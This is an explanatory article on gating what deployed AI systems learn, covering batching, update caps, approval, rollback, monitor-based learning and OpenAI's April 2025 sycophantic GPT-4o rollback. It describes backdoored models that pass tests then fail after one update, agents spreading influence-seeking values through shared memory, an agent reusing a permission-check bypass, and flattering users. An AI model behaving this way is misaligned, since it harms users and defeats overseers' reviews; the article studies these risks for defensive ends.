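# Holding back what a deployed AI system learns until it has been reviewed: batching, update limits, approval and rollback

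## How deployed AI systems learn, and what it means to gate an update

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system is in use and persists from one session to the next. Chatbots and coding assistants do less of it than their users tend to think. Developers train a large language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers in its neural network that determine its behaviour, then stop adjusting them, test the model and release it. A user who points out a mistake may get better answers for the rest of the conversation, but the weights don't change, so the next user gets a model with the same fault.

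Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason why current language models are largely static. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model updated its weights on every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily corrupt it, and enough well-meant feedback could also erode its original training. But there is commercial pressure to let models keep learning. A coding model that finished training in January does not know a software library published in March, and it will repeat an error in a customer's code however often the customer corrects it. Some developers have therefore begun to let systems learn in use, although most safety testing assumes that a model stays the same after it is deployed.

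### Why a safety test expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen before evaluation, users receive the same model that testers examined. The testers may have missed something, but what they established about the model holds until the developer releases the next version, which they then test.

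If a deployed model keeps learning, its weights in month six differ from those the testers saw. The Oxford initiative illustrates the consequence with an imaginary coding assistant. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of those who object are honest security professionals. If the assistant updates on whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Its skills may have improved over the same period, but its values (what it pursues, refuses and prioritises, as shown by its behaviour) have also changed. Drift is the accumulated difference in behaviour between the version in service and the reference version, which is the last version that had a full review.

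That story is a thought experiment, but measured evidence from laboratory retraining points the same way. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small, older model from Meta, on one specialist domain after another. Ordinary training cut its safety score by 47.8 points. A method that protected the parts of the model most involved in safe behaviour kept 93% of the original score and gave up at most 1.3 points of skill in the new domains. The researchers chose the training material themselves, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of what live user feedback would do to a current model, but the result does show that safety training can erode when nobody intends it.

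A tester might hope to settle the matter in advance, by checking before release whether a model will stay safe under later updates. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test confined to a model's inputs and outputs can do this. Their argument starts from two layers of a network that multiply an input x by the matrices W₁ and then W₂. Insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them, and the output does not change:

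W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁x = W₂W₁x

The two networks give identical answers to every question but respond differently to training, because the size and direction of each weight adjustment depend on A. Someone who chooses A carefully can make the network give a forbidden answer after one training step on harmless data. The team then trained real language models to behave this way. The models passed standard tests for privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, but failed after a single benign update. Because the team built this fragility in deliberately, the result shows that it can exist undetected, but not how often it arises by accident.

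An updated version that is not yet serving users is called a candidate, and operators should test the candidate itself. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of already capable models, adds that the evaluation must show what changed from the starting checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state that its operator can restore. A candidate can get a good final score and still do worse at something the earlier version did well.

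Constantly testing the live system is a poor substitute for reviewing updates before release. A model that learns from its interactions will learn from the tests too, and may get better at passing them without getting safer, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also notes. Testing a candidate version with its learning switched off avoids this problem.

Updating a model puts more than its test scores out of date. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) list what a released model gathers over its life: a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests, and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one exact file. They consider the loss of this certification, rather than computing time, the main constraint on continual learning in deployment.

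### Weights, memory store and standing instructions

A system can keep what it learns in three places: its weights; a memory store, which is text or data outside the weights that an agent reads and writes across sessions; and its standing instructions, the text it receives at the start of every task that tells it how to behave. From here on, "update" means any lasting change to one of these that comes from experience. The Oxford initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to weights, whereas the newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies it to all three. The wider usage suits a discussion of review because a lasting change in behaviour can do harm wherever the system keeps it.

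How easily a reviewer can check what a system has learned depends on where it is stored. According to Transformer, Anthropic's Claude keeps what it remembers about a user in a separate database, which it consults much as it would an attached file. A person can open, read and delete an entry. Standing instructions are just as easy to read, and an editor can compare two versions line by line and restore the old wording. But an instruction affects every task, while a memory entry affects only those for which the system retrieves it. Gradient Flow rates both routes as comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. Still, a reviewer who reads a note that a certain customer's security questions are legitimate has to run tests to find out how broadly the agent will apply it.

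Weights contain no such text. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, a specialist looking at values such as -0.180 and -0.080 would struggle to tell even what sort of model they belong to. The article also describes an exception. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had recognised from weights alone that a small network played the video game Pong, and had repaired a fault in a small language model by editing its weights. The models it worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Reviewers still have to judge a weight update to a commercial-size model by the behaviour it produces.

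An operator who has kept a checkpoint can undo a weight update by restoring that checkpoint, but this also removes every useful lesson the model has learned since then. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states that nobody knows how to reliably remove a single bad lesson. Some methods make updates easier to undo by storing each one apart from the main weights. Liu and colleagues write new facts into a separate file, and subtracting that file restores the released model bit for bit. They do not claim that the released model's test results carry over to the updated one, but the operator still has a fixed version to compare it with and return to.

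### What learns after release in late 2026

No major general-purpose model is known to rewrite its weights as people use it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that no laboratory had released one by December 2025. That winter Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily during 2026. On 2 December 2026, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* still described the models companies use as unable to learn continuously from their surroundings. A lawyer writing in Mint in 2026 guessed that safety concerns are holding the laboratories back, but catastrophic forgetting seems at least as likely a cause.

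Narrower products do update weights from live use. The coding-assistant company Cursor reports producing a new checkpoint every five hours. Trajectory, a startup, sells a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's own applications. Inc. Russia names the legal-software firm Harvey and the finance firm Rogo among Trajectory's users. Trajectory's founders insist that people keep control of the training, which they regard as the difference between their product and unsupervised self-improvement.

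Far more products learn without changing the main model, and memory features are now common in assistants. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September 2026, learn from feedback and remember how a user likes to work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), which does not specify where the lessons are stored. Devotion AI Labs, the subject of the Tech.eu article, fits neither group neatly because it leaves the large model unchanged but trains a companion model, which learns how an organisation works and refines each prompt before the large model receives it. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. The essay *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and better use of them will make continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough.

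On 27 October 2026, Google Research published a method that gives a language model scheduled "sleep". During use, the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. During sleep, it works offline to move that information into slower weights and rehearses on material it generates itself. When tested on a series of unfamiliar languages, the model forgot almost nothing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The schedule would give a developer a natural time to review what the model has learned, though the article warns that if Google ships the design, nobody outside the company will see the cycle.

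In November, a group at the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that an openly available model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers asked for a person to approve every model made this way. Ten days later, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

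### Four levers on the pace of change

A gate is the test or approval that a candidate version must pass before it takes effect. Developers can use four methods to keep change slower than review. Batching collects many updates into one candidate so that reviewers don't face more versions than they can examine. An update cap limits how far an update may move the system, to keep a candidate from differing so much from its predecessor that earlier findings no longer apply to it. Requiring approval keeps a change from taking effect before anyone has checked it. Rollback puts an earlier checkpoint back into service when a fault gets through review and appears only in use.

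The effect of a cap on updates depends on where the developer measures from. Suppose each update may move the system by at most a distance c. If the developer measures from the previous version, fourteen steps in the same direction can move the system 14c away from anything reviewers have seen. If the developer measures from the reference version, the total stays within c. The effect also depends on what the developer measures, because a small change in weights can be a large change in behaviour. Liu and colleagues confined every weight to a narrow interval around its released value. When they forced an update whose training had already gone wrong back inside those limits, it stayed wrong, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of about two million, compared with between 11 and 29 for the intact model.

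### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose batches close every B days and a review takes R days. Experience that arrives at a steady rate waits B/2 days on average for its batch to close, and then R days for the reviewers:

average delay = B/2 + R

When B and R are both 14 days, the average wait is 21 days. A lesson that arrives just before the batch closes waits 14 days, and one that arrives just after the previous batch closed waits 28. The formula leaves out the time to train the candidate and assumes reviewers start work on the day a batch closes.

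| Batch closes every | Review takes | Average delay | Longest delay | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 days | 17.5 days | 21 days | 52 |
| 14 days | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days | 26 |
| 28 days | 14 days | 28 days | 42 days | 13 |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 26 |

Shortening the review by a day cuts the delay by a full day, while shortening the batch interval by a day cuts it by only half a day and adds reviews. When batches close faster than reviews finish, reviews overlap, as in the top row, where two candidates are always under review at once. Developers must then either build the newer candidate on the older one before it is approved, and start again if reviewers reject the older one, or leave out what the older one learned.

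Without a gate, updates take effect without waiting for review, and the reviewers fall behind. If a system updates daily and they spend two weeks on one version, 14 unreviewed updates will have taken effect by the time they finish. With an update every five hours, that number rises to 67. Their findings may accurately describe a version that is no longer in use.

Gating delays useful learning, including corrections. If users teach a system that one of its answers is dangerous, that correction waits with every other update unless the operator keeps a faster route for urgent repairs. Gating also blocks some useful learning, because a test strict enough to stop most harmful changes will stop some good ones too, and a cap on updates can keep the system from fully learning a lesson. When Liu and colleagues taught a model six tasks in sequence under their limits, its recall of newly taught material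 fell from 0.76 on the first task to 0.38 by the end, though the limits may not account for all of that fall. The delay is easy to compute from the schedule. Wrongful rejection is harder to measure, because the developer has to find out how rejected candidates would have performed in service without deploying them.

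## Researchers' proposals for releasing learning only at the pace of review

Researchers have proposed several procedures for deciding when an AI system may start using what it has learned, most of them in 2025 and 2026. As far as outsiders know, nobody has run these procedures on a major general-purpose model, so the case for them rests mainly on argument and partly on experiments on smaller or related problems.

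### Bounded, readable updates and unbounded, opaque ones

According to the forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, how dangerous a learning agent becomes depends heavily on whether its updates are bounded and whether people can read them. Bounded updates can move the agent only a limited distance from the checkpoint that its developer tested before release. Readable updates, such as notes in plain language, let a person see what the agent has learned, whereas most weight changes are opaque. The post treats both properties as matters of degree and allows that people may be able to interpret some weight changes.

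They reach this view by asking how an agent's values could change in use. One way is through the job itself. Before release, a developer picks the training exercises, removes those that reward bad behaviour and adds material that teaches good conduct, but after release the agent learns from its work. They compare this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. They also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Bounding an agent's updates limits how much it can absorb from such lessons.

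An agent may also revise its values by thinking about them. If it notices that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, it may rank one above the other. An agent with a memory store can save that conclusion, and agents that share a store can pass it to one another. The post discusses Alex Mallen's argument that values which seek long-term influence are particularly likely to spread this way, because an agent that holds them has a motive to instil them in later copies of itself. Mallen also argues that most such values are dangerous.

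If updates are bounded and readable, a developer can find an agent's conclusion in a text file, notice when the same idea turns up in other copies of the agent, and delete the memories if the agent strays too far from the tested checkpoint. The developer can do none of this with unbounded, opaque updates, so the authors expect every risk on their list to be much more severe, and they hope companies will not release such agents to the public. They report no experiment that measures how much a bound or a readable format reduces drift, so the size of the benefit is a guess. They also point out that text has a drawback, because an agent whose lessons are all in files can reproduce its personality by copying the files, without stealing any weights.

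### Releasing snapshots of a model that learns in private

The same post sketches how a company could use unbounded learning without exposing the public to it:

1. The company lets a general-purpose model learn freely, but only its own staff and a few trusted partners with hard research problems can use it.
2. From time to time it saves a copy, or snapshot, whose weights no longer change.
3. It runs its full set of pre-release evaluations on the snapshot.
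4. If the snapshot passes, it replaces the previous one in customers' products.
5. The company releases the next snapshot only when it has had time to evaluate that one just as thoroughly.

The researchers present this as a forecast of what companies may do, and they are unsure how likely it is. The public version would always lag behind the private model by at least the time one evaluation takes.

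This gate protects customers from any fault that a full evaluation can find, but it doesn't protect the company's own staff. They work with a model that has changed since its last review, and they may give it access to the company's code and systems. The authors don't know whether harm from learning agents would come mainly from internal or external use. They also note that regulators might object to a large gap between the model a company uses internally and the one it sells.

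A snapshot's evaluation also does not cover what customers' agents store in memory between releases. HunterJay's essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example. A model can take in a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and uses half of them for the current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, it fills that space in 50 days. By then the developer has launched a better version, which inherits the notes and compresses them. The developer has tested the new weights, but not in combination with 50 days of notes from one customer's office. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem: safety properties that hold for each update separately may fail when memories, weights, tools and permissions change together.

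### Retraining character before each release

Character training adjusts a model's weights to give it a stable personality and values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as more robust than asking for the same traits in a prompt, but largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. The forum post suggests that laboratories might require character training for as long as a model keeps learning. It cites a protocol from Jackson and colleagues (2026), in which a model receives a small amount of character training each day before it returns to service.

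Regular retraining could counteract the gradual loss of safe behaviour that the *SafeAnchor* researchers measured, but only for the traits it covers, and it can unintentionally change others. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more inclined to mention goblins. Cost is another obstacle. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025, Chan describes post-training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, as a massive expense that developers cannot keep repeating. A small daily dose would avoid most of that expense, but the forum post gives no evidence on how small a dose still works.

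A daily cycle also leaves no time for an evaluation that takes weeks, so the developer trusts that the character training worked instead of checking. A developer could combine character training with snapshots by training each snapshot this way and then evaluating the result.

### Learning only from outputs that pass a check

A forum post proposes tying learning to the decisions of a monitor, a second model that checks an agent's outputs and rejects any that look unsafe, after which the agent tries again. The system holds back its update until the agent produces an output that the monitor accepts, and it never learns from the rejected ones. Its authors don't expect this to reduce capability much.

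The rule catches lessons that are visible in a single output but misses those that build up from many acceptable ones, as with the Oxford initiative's imaginary coding assistant. Attackers can exploit this weakness by feeding a learning agent one harmless-looking example at a time. When a customer instead uploads a dataset to a company's retraining service, the company's filters can examine all of it at once. Batching would allow a similar check, since the developer could hold accepted outputs until the batch closes and examine them together. Readable memory also helps, because a filter can then check what the agent kept as well as what it saw.

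Holding back the latest update takes few resources, but undoing older ones may take many. An operator who wants an agent to redo an action from several steps ago needs a snapshot from before that action. The researchers think keeping so many snapshots might take too many resources for an agent with a large memory store.

### Drift bounds, logs and parts that do not learn

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests rules that regulators could impose on systems that learn in service. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and drifting too far would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The developer would also keep detailed logs of what the model learned, so that investigators could work out how its behaviour had changed. Small updates would take effect without review, which makes this scheme faster than reviewing every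 update but lets a harmful change reach users if the developer measures distance badly.

Gong and colleagues offer a measure based on behaviour. Let r(S; J, E) be the rate at which system S does a particular kind of harm when evaluator J judges it in test environment E. The change in risk from one version to the next is

Δr = r(S_new; J\*, E\*) − r(S_old; J\*, E\*)

where the asterisks mean that both versions face the same evaluator and the same environment. Putting the reference version in place of the old one gives the drift since the last full review. If the developer changes evaluators between the two measurements, a stricter judge can make an unchanged system look more dangerous, and a more lenient one can hide real drift. But a fixed set of tests will miss new kinds of fault, so the developer has to add tests while continuing to run the old ones. A limit on the weights would be easier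 to compute but, as Liu and colleagues' failed update showed, it guarantees little about behaviour.

The Oxford initiative also suggests dividing a model into stable components, which hold its safe behaviour, and plastic ones, which learn from use. Chan explores a similar idea through the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which new experience touches the outer beliefs and people hold more tightly to those at the centre, such as rules of logic and fundamental values. Chan asks whether developers could give a network an unchanging core by adapting existing methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

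Present-day networks do not divide so neatly. The Oxford initiative stresses that a model's skills and its safety training share the same weights, and Chan cites research finding that skills rest on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate. The *SafeAnchor* result suggests that partial separation can work. However, Chan also cites evidence that further training tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour around older mechanisms. If so, a protected core could stay intact while the parts around it learn to override it. A core that never changed would also preserve any mistakes in the original values. The Oxford initiative concedes that none of its suggestions is fully developed.

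### Stopping when behaviour becomes unpredictable

Tests of a system's current version do not show what it will learn next. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that, for agents that modify themselves, a certificate for the present agent does not cover the learner that will produce its successors. Pacchiardi and colleagues respond by trying to forecast where learning will lead, and by letting the system learn only as far as the forecasts hold.

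The researchers describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). Before release, evaluators run copies of the system through long simulated histories in a sandbox, a closed test environment. They write some of these histories themselves, simulated users produce others by reacting to the system, and in some the system chooses what to do next. At regular intervals the evaluators switch learning off, test the copy and record the results. They then train a predictive monitor on these results. The monitor uses the system's present state and expected inputs to forecast how its behaviour will change, and estimates how uncertain that forecast is.

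Developers can use the forecasts in two ways. Gated adaptation stops the system from accumulating experience beyond the point where prediction is reliable. Circuit breakers pause or roll back learning when the monitor detects that behaviour is becoming unpredictable or heading into territory the sandbox did not explore.

How long a system can learn between reviews then depends on how quickly small differences grow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly exponentially, to δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. If evaluators can tolerate an error no larger than Δ, their forecasts are useful until

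T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every ten sessions and evaluators can tolerate an error 1,000 times its initial size. Their forecasts would last about 100 sessions, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would add only about 33. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in AI systems that learn but do not claim to have observed it at this scale. They recommend update rules that pull similar states closer together over time, since small errors would then shrink and forecasts would last longer.

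A learning system's history may also determine which of several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, it settles into. Even if every sandbox run ends in good behaviour, a rare sequence of inputs may still lead to a bad pattern, which can persist long after those inputs stop. Pausing learning would then preserve the fault, so the operator would have to restore an earlier checkpoint. Showing that no bad pattern exists would require knowledge of every state the system could reach.

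Pacchiardi and colleagues introduce gated adaptation and circuit breakers in a sentence each and test neither. Their working example of a predictive monitor, by Bigelow and colleagues, forecasts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context, which involves no lasting update to the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also accept that chaos and multiple attractors may be unavoidable in general-purpose learning systems, and think only experiments on today's systems can settle the question.

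### Four controls on each update

Gong and colleagues consider systems that help to improve themselves. In their main example, a coding agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission check. If the agent uses it once and keeps no record, the fault ends with the task. If it saves the workaround as a reusable skill and scores well with it, later tasks will call on that skill, and a model trained on those tasks may learn the same shortcut. They recommend four controls:

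- Modification boundaries limit what the system may change. The agent may propose new skills, but it cannot edit the security tests or widen its own permissions. The system also checks where information came from before letting it shape an update.
- Pre-commit gating keeps the proposed skill apart from the active system while testers try it out, either in a sandbox or in shadow execution, where it runs alongside the live system without taking effect. Testers also check how it combines with other components.
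- Independent authorisation gives the power to approve an update to someone other than whoever proposed it. A good test result is evidence for the approver, not permission in itself.
- Lineage records link each accepted update to its source, test results, approver and permission changes, and to anything built on it later. If the skill proves unsafe, the operator can find the skills and models that derive from it, quarantine or retest them, and check whether the fault returns when learning resumes.

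These controls have weaknesses. A second evaluator may share the first one's blind spots, and gaps in the records limit how sure an operator can be that a repair is complete. A repaired system may pass its old tests and still have the fault in a form they miss. The paper is a survey and does not test the four controls together. It proposes applying the strictest versions to changes in shared components, evaluators or the update procedure, and lighter ones to isolated local changes, which would limit the overhead.

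A badly designed gate can also make a system more dangerous, for example by rewarding finished tasks while ignoring broken permissions. Gong and colleagues measure this by comparing the average risk of the candidates that the system proposes with the average risk of those that the gate accepts:

shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share of the proposals and pₖ is its share after selection. If the system proposes two candidates equally often, with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, the average risk is 20%. A gate that always accepts the riskier one raises this to 30%, a shift of +10 percentage points. To calculate the shift, a developer must keep and test the rejected candidates too, and those tests would also roughly show how much useful learning the gate had blocked.

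### The expense of repeated evaluation

Chan objects that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually, and imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would create 720,000 new versions a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testers should ideally examine a system after every learning step, but cannot when systems learn often and separately for each user.

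Batching answers this objection for a company with one central model, because the cost of review then depends on the number of candidates, not on how much the model learns between them. Where each customer's copy learns separately, the developer needs cheaper methods. The sandbox approach samples possible histories instead of testing every copy in service. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system treats related cases alike without needing to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since the test was written. Chan warns that nobody has yet applied such methods to continual learning and that they are probably not enough on their own.

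Memory makes evaluation harder as well as more expensive. Testers can put a newly released model through thousands of automated scenarios, but to test an agent that has worked for months, they would also need to imitate its store of notes. Mallen thinks they could generate a store of the right size but would find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that develop over that time, in which an event leads to a note, the note affects later work, and that work produces further notes.

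One reply is to regularly test copies of deployed agents with their real memories. This takes a lot of resources and may expose users' private information to the testers. A developer could instead test without long memories and hope that the results carry over to agents that have them. The forum post expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough for bounded, text-based learning, but offers no such hope for opaque updates.

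### Byrnes's argument for weight updates

Steven Byrnes, whom the forum post quotes, argues that bounded learning cannot do everything people want from AI. He has in mind the open-ended learning humans have done since about 30,000 BC, in which they invented new fields and then built further fields on those, without outside help. Language models struggle with large bodies of interconnected ideas that were not in their original training. Byrnes thinks a system that kept its weights fixed and held whole new sciences in its context window, the text it can take in at once, would have an extreme version of this problem. He doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way at all, but argues that if they can, their weights will have to keep changing.

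*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives a related reason. A model trained to imitate a learner has its weights frozen when training ends, so it would have to reproduce, with its temporary activity alone, what the learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. A reply on the same page is that the model can also write notes to itself, such as where to look the next time a similar bug appears. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, suggests that weight updates, unlike notes, could form abstractions the model did not have before.

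Others expect notes to handle much of what a deployed system needs to learn. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context. HunterJay is fairly confident that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. That view is compatible with Byrnes's argument, since answering a company's phones and founding a new science are very different tasks. The forum post accepts both points, suggesting that bounded, readable updates may be enough to automate most office jobs, while mathematics or cancer research might need unbounded changes to weights.

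Even if Byrnes is right, what such a system learns could still be reviewed before release, because the snapshot procedure allows unlimited learning in private and delays only its release. But the further a candidate moves from the reference version, the less the previous review applies to it, so each snapshot would need a full evaluation. A model that had founded a new field might also know things its reviewers could not check.

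### Rivals without gates

The forum post predicts that once continual learning is common, developers will release open-source agents with unbounded updates. If those agents are much more capable than bounded ones, companies that would otherwise have held back may release unbounded agents too. The snapshot forecast assumes that this pressure does not arise. Review gates are part of an operator's procedures, so anyone who downloads an open model's weights can train them further without review.

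The best reply to this objection is that the capability gap may be small. If readable memory is good enough for most paid work, a company that reviews its updates loses little in that market, though it could still fall behind in advanced research. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect commercial and reputational pressure to persuade some companies to adopt controls, but think the rest will probably need regulation.

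## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

ChatGPT's ordinary release process already includes several measures that researchers propose. OpenAI combines many training changes into one candidate, tests it and keeps the previous version in case the new one fails. In April 2025 a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, got through the tests but flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what happened in a short statement from 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the release process in detail. Sycophancy here means pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

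OpenAI collected users' ratings of GPT-4o's answers, trained the model on them and released the result as a new version, so everything the model learned from the ratings had to pass a review before release.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, edits its standing instructions |
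| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | All users are back on the previous version; OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second explanation |

### What the update combined

OpenAI's staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model. The April changes were meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. In the public release note, which BGR reprinted, OpenAI also promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded.

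During reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, several reward signals together score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

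Changes that look harmless one at a time can together push a model towards flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three new changes shifts the scores by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards it.

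OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that removed the changes one by one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a similar but simpler cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

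### What each check found

Offline evaluations test a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, without live users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The April candidate generally did well, including on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI counted these results in the candidate's favour, but later decided that the tests had been too narrow and shallow to catch sycophancy.

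Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked how the model answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It measured deception and hallucination (stating invented facts as true) mainly to track progress, so a poor result there would not normally stop a release. OpenAI does not give the April candidate's safety results, but it says it runs its safety checks before letting users try a candidate, so this one presumably passed.

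In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the current one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, several candidates reached this stage, and one that OpenAI's staff called HH stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. This result mattered most in the decision to launch.

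Only the expert testers objected. They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and they talk to each candidate model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

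OpenAI employees gave the reporters a stronger version. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations, and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But if the employees are right, testers had identified the fault before release, and the company had no procedure for stopping the release because of their finding.

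### Why no test looked for flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test that measured it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring their users and people becoming emotionally reliant on them, but had not yet turned this work into release tests. Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI lacked one.

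The gap arose partly because OpenAI's tests that could block a release focused on people who want to misuse a model, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith. The company also says it had not realized how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The A/B test could not catch the model's excessive flattery because, like the training, it relied partly on users' ratings. If users reward flattery, training makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores higher in the test. Testers needed a measure that did not depend on immediate approval, such as whether the model would criticise a set of bad business plans.

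Batching had given the reviewers one fixed model and time to examine it, but more time alone would not have produced that measure. Another two weeks of the same A/B test would mainly have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked HH. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that some users might have tired of the praise, but the test would still have counted anyone who grew attached to the model as satisfied.

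### Weighing a hunch against good numbers

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back a model that did well on every measure because a few testers were uneasy about it. They launched it, and OpenAI has since called that the wrong decision. There was a case for launching at the time, because expert testers can mistake an unfamiliar tone for a fault, and a company that stops every update one of them dislikes will lose many good ones.

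But a good result counts against a warning only if the result would probably have been worse had the warning been right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. The chance that an update which makes them uneasy is faulty is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

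Suppose the A/B test favours 80% of sound updates and 90% of flattering ones, because people like flattery. If flattery is the fault that the testers sensed, a favourable A/B result raises the chance of a fault from 17% to about 19%, so it should have made the managers slightly more worried.

A probability in that range justifies holding the update for a few days while someone writes a test for whatever bothers the testers, but not discarding it. Users would have gone a few more days without better problem-solving and fresher data.

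### A full release in two days

Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's A/B test served as that small stage. After the test, the company began releasing the update on Thursday, extended it to everyone on Friday, and only then spent two days monitoring early use.

A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a stage covering 5% of them would still have reached 25 million. Whether it would have revealed the fault depends on what OpenAI was monitoring. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

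Average ratings are a poor way to find harm that affects few people. After August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure comes from a later period, so it doesn't measure the effect of the April update. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average rating, although a reviewer could read all their conversations in a day.

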